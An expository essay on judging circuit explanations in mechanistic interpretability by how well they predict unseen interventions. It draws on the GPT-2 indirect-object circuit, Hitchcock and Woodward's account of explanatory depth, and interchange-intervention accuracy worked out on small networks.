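# Predicting unseen interventions as a measure of how deep a circuit explanation goes

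## Circuits, interventions and the idea of explanatory depth

A circuit explanation describes which parts of a neural network produce one of its behaviours, how those parts connect and what each one computes. These explanations are a main product of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers can now produce them faster than they can judge them, and the philosophy of science offers one way to judge them. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argued that an explanation is deeper when it answers a wider range of "what if things had been different" questions. An experimenter can answer such questions about a neural network directly, by changing an input or an internal value and running the network again.

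### A circuit for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names was 3.56 logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. Most of the experiments below measure changes in that gap.

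Inside the model, each word of the sentence has a list of numbers, and two kinds of component read these numbers and add to them. Attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's, while MLP blocks transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Drawing the components as points and the flow of information between them as lines gives a graph of the whole computation. A circuit is a piece of that graph responsible for some behaviour.

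The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads, and three classes of head perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Together, these heads list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The remaining classes include heads that detect the repetition by another route and, surprisingly, heads that make the correct answer less likely. The circuit consists of the 26 heads and their connections, and a circuit explanation adds the account of how they remove the repeated name.

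### Interventions as what-if questions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal value of the network, with everything downstream recomputed. Three kinds matter here, each corresponding to a different type of what-if question.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but later components may depend on its average value as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head is writing some name but erases which name it is, so the ablation tests what the model would answer without that head's information about the particular names. The three-step story implies that the model should lose the answer without the name movers, but when Wang and colleagues ablated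 all three at once, the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name mover heads".

An interchange intervention replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another specific input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the procedure with capital cities. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", called the source, and stores its internal values. The same sentence about Germany, called the base, gives "Berlin". The researcher then runs the base again, but overwrites one component's value with the stored value from the source. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on. Many researchers call the same operation activation patching.

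Interchange can separate hypotheses that ablation cannot. For example, the heads that detect the repetition could pass on either the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues overwrote the output of these heads with values from sentences in which the position information was altered, and the gap fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the values came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the gap fell by less than 8% as much, which shows that the heads pass on the position.

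These operations test different things. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-option questions about capitals. Setting the neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but giving them the values they take on other capital questions made almost no difference. Their values were nearly the same whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needs, and there was no sign that it removed any information about Paris. Someone who had run only the zero ablation could easily have concluded that these neurons stored the capital of France.

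The third kind of intervention changes the input and leaves the inside of the network alone. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead, which leaves "Mary" as the only unrepeated name, produced errors just 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone did not cause the confusion. Taken literally, the three-step rule leaves no name to output when both occur twice, yet the model still favoured the right one in about three-quarters of cases. The explanation was therefore a real but partial success, since it predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Wang and colleagues also concede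 that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth

Hitchcock and Woodward had falling bodies and growing plants in mind. In a companion paper, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, they opposed the long-dominant view that every successful explanation must appeal to a law of nature. What an explanation needs, on their account, is a generalization that shows what the outcome depends on. They give explanations this canonical form:

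X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The Xs are the explanatory variables, Y is the variable whose value needs explaining, and g is the explanatory generalization. In the sentence task, the Xs could be the three names in order, Y the name the model outputs, and g the rule "return the name that occurs once".

The stated values must be at least roughly true of the system, and g must remain true under some testing interventions. An intervention is what Woodward calls an "idealized experimental manipulation", which changes an X and affects Y only through that change. Watering a plant with a hose so strong that it damages the plant is therefore not an intervention on water. An intervention is a testing one only if g implies that it would change the outcome from its actual value.

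Without this last requirement, a claim could stay true too easily. A correct statement about a plant's height remains true when the price of tea in China changes, but that teaches us nothing about plants. Many interventions on a network are similarly irrelevant to the behavior being explained. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output in turn, only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect, so predicting little change every time would have been right for most of the 144 heads.

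To show how depth comes in degrees, Hitchcock and Woodward start from a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertilizer X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown sources of error. This is nowhere near a law of nature. But suppose that, had the plant received somewhat more water and fertilizer (ΔX₁ and ΔX₂), its height would have changed by roughly a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. Then the equation does explain the height, because it gives correct information about what the height depends on. It explains only a little, since the straight-line relation will hold over a modest range of changes. A theory of the plant's physiology should go on holding where the straight line fails. The set of interventions under which a generalization stays true is its range of invariance, and a wider range makes for a deeper explanation.

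Their other example is the step from Galileo to Newton. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall in metres to its duration in seconds, h = 4.9t². It gives the right time for many heights, but it fails for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius, and on other planets. An object dropped from 4.9 metres lands after one second on earth and after about 1.6 seconds on Mars. Newton's theory includes the planet's mass and radius as variables, so one can change them and still compute the right time. Hitchcock and Woodward list several ways for one explanation to be deeper than another, and they suggest that the most fundamental may be making explicit a dependence on something the other explanation treats as fixed background.

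In the sentence task, the rule "return the name that occurs once" resembles Galileo's law. It gives the right output for nearly any pair of names in the template, but it has no variable for what any attention head carries, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of patching one. The circuit explanation includes those internal values as variables.

Depth in this sense differs from scope, which is the number of systems a generalization applies to. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine one neural circuit that occurs in both snails and humans, and another that occurs in only one species of snail. If the generalizations about the two circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, the explanations are equally deep. By the same reasoning, applying only to GPT-2 small does not make an explanation shallower.

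### A measure, and what it might be measuring

Nobody can double the mass of the earth to test Newton's theory, but neural networks are much easier to experiment on. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only the computation required limits experimental access to them. They also hold that explaining a behaviour involves answering what-if questions about it, and they think explanation is best studied in connection with prediction. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, had already applied the philosophical account to explanations of AI systems, although his criteria also count broader scope towards depth.

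Together, these ideas suggest a way to test a circuit explanation. Researchers would choose a set of interventions whose results were not used to find the explanation, write down what it implies for each one, and then run them all. The share of these unseen what-if questions that the explanation answers correctly might serve as a measure of its depth.

Such a measure is attractive because the usual test, faithfulness, rules out too few circuits. Faithfulness is how closely the output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the model's score of 3.56, while a naive version without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer came within 0.1. On faithfulness alone, the cruder account looks at least as good. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two with further interventions, removing the same heads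 from a circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. When they removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads, their circuit stayed close to the model and the naive one did not.

Researchers often find many candidate circuits for the same behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found them in networks small enough to list every possible circuit. In larger models, Yavuz patched groups of 12 neurons to try to change the answer to a riddle-like question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba", and then tested every subset of each group. When patching the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change it alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

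However, candidate circuits that look different can be versions of a single explanation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the input words were. The circuits differed in structure, but a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model, and internal values from one condition worked in another.

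In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the indirect-object task, using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. The circuits also behaved differently, agreeing on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance. Some of this disagreement means little, because the smallest circuits were right only about half the time and so hardly explain a model that almost never fails. Even so, an analyst who reports one circuit from one combination of settings has given little reason to prefer it to a circuit found with another.

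Studying a model's answers more closely will not reveal the mechanism behind them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. Each of the six models solved between 98.9% and 99.8% of the sentences. But the smallest set of heads sufficient to carry the answer had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models, and only interventions revealed this difference.

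There is good reason to score explanations on interventions, but it is less clear what a high score would show. An explanation might do well because it captures what the behaviour depends on, or because the test interventions resemble the ones used to build it. After their circuit had passed tests that removed random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, Wang and colleagues searched step by step for the sets whose removal would produce the largest difference between circuit and model. The largest difference they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap between the names, and their circuit did about as badly on this search as the naive one. A tester who stopped after the random sets would have called the explanation deep, while one who began with the search would have seen little difference between the two circuits, so a high score may reflect only the kinds of intervention that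 someone thought to try.

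## Turning what-if questions into a score

To compute the share of what-if questions that an explanation answers correctly, a tester has to decide which questions to include and how much each one counts. Most of the difficulties with such a score come from this decision. Hitchcock and Woodward could avoid it because they only compared explanations with one another, without giving any of them a number.

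### The formula

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that many tests of circuits and similar explanations share one statistical form. The tester draws an input, draws an intervention, gives the result a mark between 0 and 1, and averages the marks. For an explanation H of a network N, this gives

Score(H) = 𝔼[ A( H(x, i), N(x, i) ) ], with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

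where 𝔼 stands for the average over all draws.

D is the input distribution, the rule for drawing inputs. In the sentence task, it could be Wang and colleagues' templates filled with random names. Π is the intervention distribution, the rule for drawing interventions. One such rule picks any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with equal probability and replaces the head's output with its average. N(x, i) is what the network does on input x under intervention i, and H(x, i) is what the explanation implies it will do. A measures their agreement. The simplest version gives 1 if the predicted and actual names match and 0 if they differ. A graded version could measure how close the predicted gap between the names is to the real one.

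The three-step story about the sentence task mentions "the position of the repeated name", but the network contains only lists of numbers. Working out H(x, i) therefore requires an alignment map, which specifies which numbers stand for that position. Asiaee treats the map as part of what the test evaluates, so a good story can score poorly if its map is bad.

The tester also chooses which outcome to compare. Most tests compare only the final output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard that also requires the explanation's values for each layer to match the network's.

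This score differs from the size of an intervention's effect, which papers on circuits report more often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the average effect as the model's performance without the intervention minus its performance with it, averaged over prompts. A large effect shows that a component matters to the behaviour, but not that an explanation predicted the effect.

Nobody can run every combination of input and intervention, so testers estimate the score from a sample. Under a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 random draws are enough to put the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true score with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. This guarantee holds only if the tester sets the number of draws in advance, rather than stopping when the result looks good.

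An average can hide an error that is rare but systematic. An explanation that is wrong on 1% of draws still scores 99%, and the tester needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation grows in proportion to how rare its failures are.

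The alternative is to score an explanation by its worst error, as *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) does. But a single strange intervention can then decide the result, and in a large network the tester can't feasibly search enough interventions to be sure of having found the worst one. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they searched for damaging sets of heads, and their circuit did badly on it after doing well on random sets.

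### Why a count is not enough

Marcellesi (2012) argued in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a talk given in Montréal, that we cannot score explanations by counting the interventions under which they hold. In the talk's example, a generalization describes how the position of a car's gear stick determines the gear. If it holds when the driver moves the stick to third with a particular hand movement, it also holds for movements that differ from that one by a millimetre, by half a millimetre, and so on without end. If possibilities are dense in this way, every generalization that explains anything holds under infinitely many interventions, so the counts cannot rank one explanation above another.

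A probability distribution solves this problem because it can give an infinite set of interventions a finite weight, but someone has to choose the distribution. Suppose a tester ignores air resistance and marks Galileo's law as right for falls of up to 10 kilometres and wrong for longer ones. If the tester draws heights evenly between 0 and 100 kilometres, the law scores 10%. If the tester draws fall times evenly over the same range, it scores about 32%, because fall time grows with the square root of height. If the tester makes each tenfold step from 1 metre to 100 kilometres equally likely, it scores 80%, because four of the five steps lie within the law's range. Only the distribution differs between these tests, and the physics of falling bodies doesn't determine which one is right.

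Researchers often use a default weighting for interventions. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) acknowledges that it must choose how to weight the many detailed interventions that could correspond to one change in a simplified variable, and makes them all equally likely. This choice can change the score in practice. Asiaee scored one simplified version of a small image classifier at 0.990 when the test swapped each internal value with probability 0.1, and at 0.689 when the probability was 0.5.

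Some interventions should perhaps get no weight. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) attach a set of "allowed interventions" to every causal model, because some interventions are uninteresting, cannot be carried out, or have no clear meaning. They ask, for instance, what it would mean to change the temperature in the ideal gas law while keeping pressure and volume constant.

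Some comparisons, however, don't depend on the distribution. If answers are either right or wrong, and one explanation correctly answers every question that another does, plus some more, it will score at least as high under any distribution. This holds even for infinite ranges of questions, since one can contain another. But if each explanation correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong, a tester can make either one score higher by putting enough weight on the questions that only it gets right.

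Woodward accepted this limit, saying that comparing ranges gives "only a partial ordering" (quoted in Imbert 2013, *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*). Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) similarly warn in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that when ranges only partly overlap, comparing them may be impossible without some way to measure the number and importance of the circumstances. A score ranks such pairs anyway, and these are the pairs whose ranking depends on the tester's choice.

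### Weighting by importance or variety

Woodward also suggested that some changes are more important than others, depending on the context. The score can reflect this if we assign each intervention a weight for its importance and divide each weight by the total, which gives another intervention distribution. We still have to choose a distribution, but importance gives us a reason for the choice. A safety team might put most of the weight on interventions that could make a model reveal dangerous information, while someone studying grammar would weight them differently.

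The score also depends on how the tester weights different kinds of intervention. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 95% of 900 single-head ablations, 60% of 90 interchange interventions, and 30% of 10 changes to the input. Pooling all 1,000 tests gives 91%, which mostly reflects the ablations. Giving the three families equal weight gives 62%. Equal weighting seems fairer, but the result depends on how the tester divides the families. Splitting the ablations into zero ablations and mean ablations, with 95% right in each, raises the score to 70% although no prediction has changed.

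Marcellesi rejected importance and variety for another reason. Many philosophers think a good explanation should cite a cause that is proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. The standard example is a pigeon that pecks at all red targets and nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson target, "because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because it was crimson". Marcellesi argued that an explanation can be better because it cites a more proportional cause, even when its rival answers what-if questions that are just as important and more varied.

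Marcellesi returned to the problem in a doctoral dissertation, *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy* (2016). Its chapter on depth leaves out the counting argument and treats depth as a matter of which questions a generalization answers, not how many. As in the talk, the example is frozen water, this time in a room at −19.6°C. One generalization predicts whether the water freezes from whether the room is above zero, and another predicts it from the exact temperature. Both give the same answers to every what-if question about the water, so they are equally deep on Hitchcock and Woodward's account. But the one that mentions only the freezing point seems better, because it leaves out detail that makes no difference.

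An account of a circuit that lists every internal value to six decimal places could get the same score as the short account "these heads find the repeated name". This is a good objection to treating the score as a complete measure of how good an explanation is. It is a weaker objection to using the score only to measure how many what-if questions researchers can answer with an explanation, since the two accounts are equal in that respect. Researchers who prefer the shorter account will need a separate standard for simplicity.

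### Accuracy, range and background conditions

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can improve on another, and most of them affect the score. One is to be more accurate. For example, a more precise figure for gravity at a particular place makes Galileo's law more accurate there without extending it to new cases. Another is to have a wider range, which means holding under changes where the rival generalization fails. Accuracy and range often improve together. Special relativity is slightly more accurate than Newton's laws at low speeds, and it also holds at high speeds, where Newton's laws fail.

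Accuracy and breadth can also conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, a rule fitted directly to data is often more accurate in its own domain than a deeper theory. A single score has to balance the two, and the balance depends on how much error A tolerates. Suppose one explanation comes within 1% of the right value on a quarter of the tests and is useless on the rest, while another is always off by 10%. With a tolerance of 5%, the narrow explanation scores 25% and the broad one scores 0%. With a tolerance of 15%, the narrow one still scores 25%, but the broad one scores 100%. Reporting accuracy separately for each range of interventions would make this trade-off visible.

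When the ranges over which two rules hold only partly overlap, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest looking at where the actual case lies in each range. A rule that holds when a variable rises or falls from its actual value may be preferable to one that holds only when it falls. To reflect this, a tester would have to centre the intervention distribution on the network's normal values.

How an intervention sets a value can also matter. The equation relating a plant's height to its water uses the total amount, and it fails if the gardener pours all the water on the last day of the season. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the total with the amount for each week. The same problem arises in neural networks, where "remove this head" can mean setting its output to zero, to an average or to its value on another sentence. The neurons Yavuz studied gave very different results under zeroing and under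 replacement. An explanation that does not distinguish these operations is too coarse to predict all three, and a tester who uses only one of them will not discover this.

An explanation also improves when it states its background conditions, as Newton's did with the planet's mass and radius. Blanchard and colleagues call this guidance and distinguish it from breadth, which means holding in more circumstances. They compare "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease". The second is better because it names the kind of cholesterol that does the harm. But a tester who studied only people with high low-density cholesterol would give both statements the same score. Tests can detect the extra depth only if they vary the condition that the shallower explanation leaves out.

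An explanation may give no answer to some of the questions in such a test. For example, "return the name that occurs once" doesn't predict what happens when a head is patched. If the tester skips unanswered questions, an explanation that answers ten easy questions correctly and leaves a thousand hard ones unanswered scores 100%. Since depth is about the range of questions answered, missing answers should count as failures, or at best as guesses.

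### Fit without explanation

Hitchcock and Woodward constructed a false law of fall to show that a generalization can get several answers exactly right and explain nothing. They call it a "Goodmanized" version of Galileo's law, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was known for artificial concepts that fit all past observations:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = at²

Here h₀ is the height from which the object actually fell, and h₁ to hₙ are any other heights we choose. At each of these heights, one of the brackets equals zero, so the product is zero and only Galileo's law remains.

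Suppose the listed heights are 5, 10 and 20 metres, and a is 4.9. The false law gives the right time for all three. But for a fall of 5.1 metres, it gives about 1.6 seconds when the true time is about 1.0. For 7 metres, it gives 4.2 seconds instead of 1.2. For 15 metres, t² is negative, so the law gives no time. The law would score 100% on a test at the three listed heights, but close to zero on a test that drew heights evenly from 0 to 20 metres.

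Hitchcock and Woodward compare this law to a broken watch that is right twice a day. To rule out such cases, they require a generalization to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values. A tester can easily imitate this for some interventions on a network by moving an internal value a tenth of the way towards its replacement, then two tenths, and checking each time whether the explanation still predicts the result. But attention heads have no obvious neighbourhood, since two heads with consecutive numbers may have nothing in common, so the only protection is to test heads that weren't used to build the explanation.

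Marcellesi objects more generally that depth, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, is just predictive power. Suppose two equations fit the same 50 observations and both correctly predict what a 51st value would produce under intervention, but only one is right about a 52nd. Hitchcock and Woodward would call that one deeper. Marcellesi argues that it only makes one more correct prediction, and that prediction and explanation are different things.

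Predictions can be scored because experiments can check them. Marcellesi notes that an older tradition held that to explain an event is to show that one could have predicted it, while Hitchcock and Woodward require predictions of what would have happened under different conditions. But a score for these predictions leaves open whether there is an explanation behind them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies, which people can trust only on the basis of the oracle's record. Such an oracle could score 100% on every intervention, and so could the network itself if someone offered it as its own explanation.

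### Four senses of "held out"

The Goodmanized law fails as soon as someone tests it at a height that wasn't used to construct or select it. For networks, "held out" could mean four different things, depending on which part of the formula is new.

| What is new | Change in the formula | Example from the sentence task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fresh draw of x from the same D | Ablate the same heads on template sentences with other names |
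| Places, values or combinations | A fresh draw of i from the same Π | Ablate heads or groups of heads that nobody ablated while building the explanation |
| Kinds of intervention | A different Π | Build the explanation from ablations and predict interchange interventions |
| Input distributions | A different D | Build the explanation on templates and test it on sentences from novels |

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be both "predictive on new examples" and "testable by interventions". An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, a simple rule about names can make correct predictions on new sentences without implying anything about new interventions.

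New places, values and combinations are closer to what Hitchcock and Woodward had in mind. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) similarly tests whether a system that learns to predict the consequences of intervening on itself can also predict those of interventions it has not carried out. Combinations can be much harder to predict than single changes, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed all three name mover heads and other heads took over. They are also a borderline case, because testing pairs changes the distribution if the original Π drew only single heads.

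Statistical guarantees cover fresh draws from the same distribution, but not draws from a new one. If an explanation scores 95% on a large random sample of unseen ablations, it will very probably score about 95% on further ablations from the same distribution. But we can't infer from such data, however much we collect, how it will score on interchange interventions. Asiaee says explicitly that the guarantee applies to one stated metric and distribution, and does not establish whether the explanation captures the causal structure. A test on new kinds of intervention therefore gives better evidence of depth, but a failure there is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have put the network into a state it never enters in normal use.

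Researchers have studied new input distributions less than new interventions. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), earlier work on simplified causal models usually kept the environment fixed and combined errors only over interventions. That paper also combines errors over environments. Testing a circuit explanation on new input distributions could show whether it describes how the model finds indirect objects or only how the model handles one template.

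In all four senses, the tester must also keep the test results from influencing the choice of explanation. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 candidate circuits, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 100 random interventions each. If their scores vary independently, the best one will typically score about 92%. On 100 new interventions, that circuit would score about 80%. This is a realistic danger when circuit search has thousands of possible settings, as in Mahale's study.

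### When most interventions change nothing

Suppose a tester ablates 100 heads one at a time, and 90 of the ablations leave the model's answer unchanged. Someone who knows nothing about the network can score 90% by predicting "nothing changes" every time. Suppose a circuit explanation correctly predicts 8 of the 10 changes, but also predicts a change in 9 of the 90 cases where none occurs. Its predictions are right in 8 + 81 = 89 cases, so it scores 89%, one point lower than always predicting no change.

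| Prediction | Right overall | Right when the answer changed | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing changes" | 90% | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Circuit explanation | 89% | 8 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| "Everything changes" | 10% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |

A similar problem occurs in work on simplified causal models. In an example from *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), a model with only one state, which "trivially carries no information", has a lower error under intervention than a more informative model.

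Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalization to survive at least one testing intervention, which is an intervention that the generalization implies will change the outcome. "Nothing changes" never implies a change, so it has no testing interventions and does not count as an explanation, whatever it scores. The tester should therefore calculate a separate score for the interventions that change the answer. On those, the circuit explanation gets 80% and "nothing changes" gets 0%.

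That number is not enough by itself, because "everything changes" would get 100%. One option is to average the success rates for changed and unchanged answers, which gives the circuit explanation 85% and both of the empty predictions 50%. Checking how often a predicted change happens is also useful. The circuit explanation predicted 17 changes, of which 8 happened (47%). This low rate is a weakness that the other figures partly hide. When many answers are possible, the explanation should have to predict the specific new answer, since "something else" is much easier to get right than "Mary".

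The unchanged cases should stay in the test, because a prediction of no change can be informative. Imbert even argues that depth should be measured by the range of circumstances in which, according to the explanation, the outcome would stay the same. The example is Kepler's law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton's geometrical proof shows that this depends only on the force pointing towards the sun, so the law would still hold if gravity were twice as strong. In Imbert's view, this proof explains the law better than a general equation that also covers forces in other directions, because it leaves out what is irrelevant. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) gives a numerical measure of depth in physics with a similar implication, since it falls towards zero when the observed facts depend on very precise settings of even one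 parameter.

Newton's prediction is informative because someone might well have expected a stronger force to make a difference, while nobody expects the price of tea to make one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers derive from a proposed mechanism both what an intervention should change and what it should leave mostly alone, and choose interventions that distinguish between competing accounts. The formula supports this advice. When answers are marked right or wrong, two explanations get the same mark wherever they make the same prediction, so any difference between their scores comes only from the cases where they disagree. In the example, the circuit explanation and "nothing changes" disagree on 17 of the 100 ablations, so only those 17 can separate their scores. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about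 John was a useful test because their explanation predicted a different result from the rival idea that any extra text confuses the model.

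## Interchange-intervention accuracy, step by step

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the best-developed score of this kind, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicted. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more complicated system. In the formula above, each intervention i is a swap between two inputs, and A is the simple right-or-wrong version.

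### One swap, then many

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate the procedure with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They hypothesize that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. They write this down as a causal model, a small program whose variables a tester can set by hand. One variable, the carry, is 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The alignment map specifies which numbers inside the network stand for the carry.

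Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base has a carry and the source has none. If we set the carry to 0 in the simple model while it adds 17 and 25, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The tester then makes the matching swap in the network, copying the values that the alignment map picks out from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25. If the network answers 32, the explanation has passed one test. IIA is the average over many such pairs:

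IIA = 𝔼[ 1{ N(b, Z ← s) = H(b, X ← s) } ]

Here b is the base input and s is the source input. N(b, Z ← s) is the network's answer on b when its internal values Z are set to what they are on s. H(b, X ← s) is the simple model's answer on b when its variable X is set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has to work out in advance what the stored numbers mean. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) complete the map by matching the network's values on each input to the simple model's value on the same input. For example, whatever values appear in the network on 30 + 47 stand for "no carry", because that is the carry's value in the simple model. Values that no input produces get no meaning. This keeps the test away from strange internal values, but it also limits the range of what-if questions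 that IIA covers.

The choice of pairs also affects the score. If we draw sums at random, the base and the source have the same carry about half the time, and then the simple model predicts no change. A part of the network that has nothing to do with carrying would therefore score around 50%. Mueller and colleagues choose their pairs deliberately, because careless sampling can leave out the cases that distinguish one variable from another.

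### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a tiny network for a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, the answer is yes for AABB and ABCD, and no for AABC.

The obvious simple model has two intermediate variables. B₁ is true if the first pair matches, and B₂ is true if the second pair does. The model outputs yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal, a comparison called XNOR.

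The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Its first hidden layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and does the same for x₃ and x₄. At most one value in each couple is positive, so each couple adds up to the size of the difference within a pair. Call these differences d₁ = |x₁ − x₂| and d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|. After one more layer, the output is

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

An output of zero means yes and a positive output means no. The alignment map assigns the first two hidden values to B₁ and the next two to B₂. A pair counts as matching when its two hidden values are equal.

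Suppose every input is 0 or 1. Then each difference is also 0 or 1, which leaves four cases:

| d₁ | d₂ | Network's output | Network's answer | Simple model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for each variable. We don't need to run them all, because a swap only replaces one difference of 0 or 1 with another, and the result is always a row of this table. The simple model's IIA is exactly 100%.

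Now suppose the inputs can be any real numbers, with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.004. Neither pair matches, so the simple model's answer is yes and it predicts an output of zero. But the network computes 0.996 − 0.99 − 0.00396 = 0.00204, which is positive, so its answer is no.

A little algebra shows where this comes from. When d₁ is the larger difference, |d₁ − d₂| equals d₁ − d₂, and the expression inside the maximum becomes

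d₁ − d₂ − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂ = 0.01d₁ − 1.99d₂

This is positive exactly when d₂ < d₁/199. The same holds with d₁ and d₂ swapped, so the network outputs "no" exactly when the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger one. This is closer to testing whether one difference is tiny compared with the other than to testing whether the two pairs are alike.

The 1/199 rule is right in all four rows of the table and in the case where the simple model fails. Because it predicts correctly wherever the simple model does, and in more cases, it is deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense however the questions are weighted. But both explanations score 100% on inputs of 0 and 1, and further swaps between such inputs could never distinguish them.

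Widening the range of inputs does separate them, but how much depends on the distribution, as with Galileo's law. With d₁ fixed at 1 and d₂ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the simple model is still right 99.5% of the time. If d₂ is instead drawn evenly on a log scale from 0.0001 to 1, the simple model is right only 57% of the time.

Any network of this design that solves the task has a region where the simple model fails, though adjusting the weights can shrink it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger version of the network with 1 − ε in place of 0.99. With the same substitution in our small network, the threshold is ε/(2 − ε), so a smaller ε gives a smaller region. At ε = 0, however, the network's output is never positive and its answer is always yes. For the larger version, whose inputs are combinations of three shapes, its designers checked all 6,561 swaps of a single variable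 and all 531,441 swaps of both, and the simple model was right every time.

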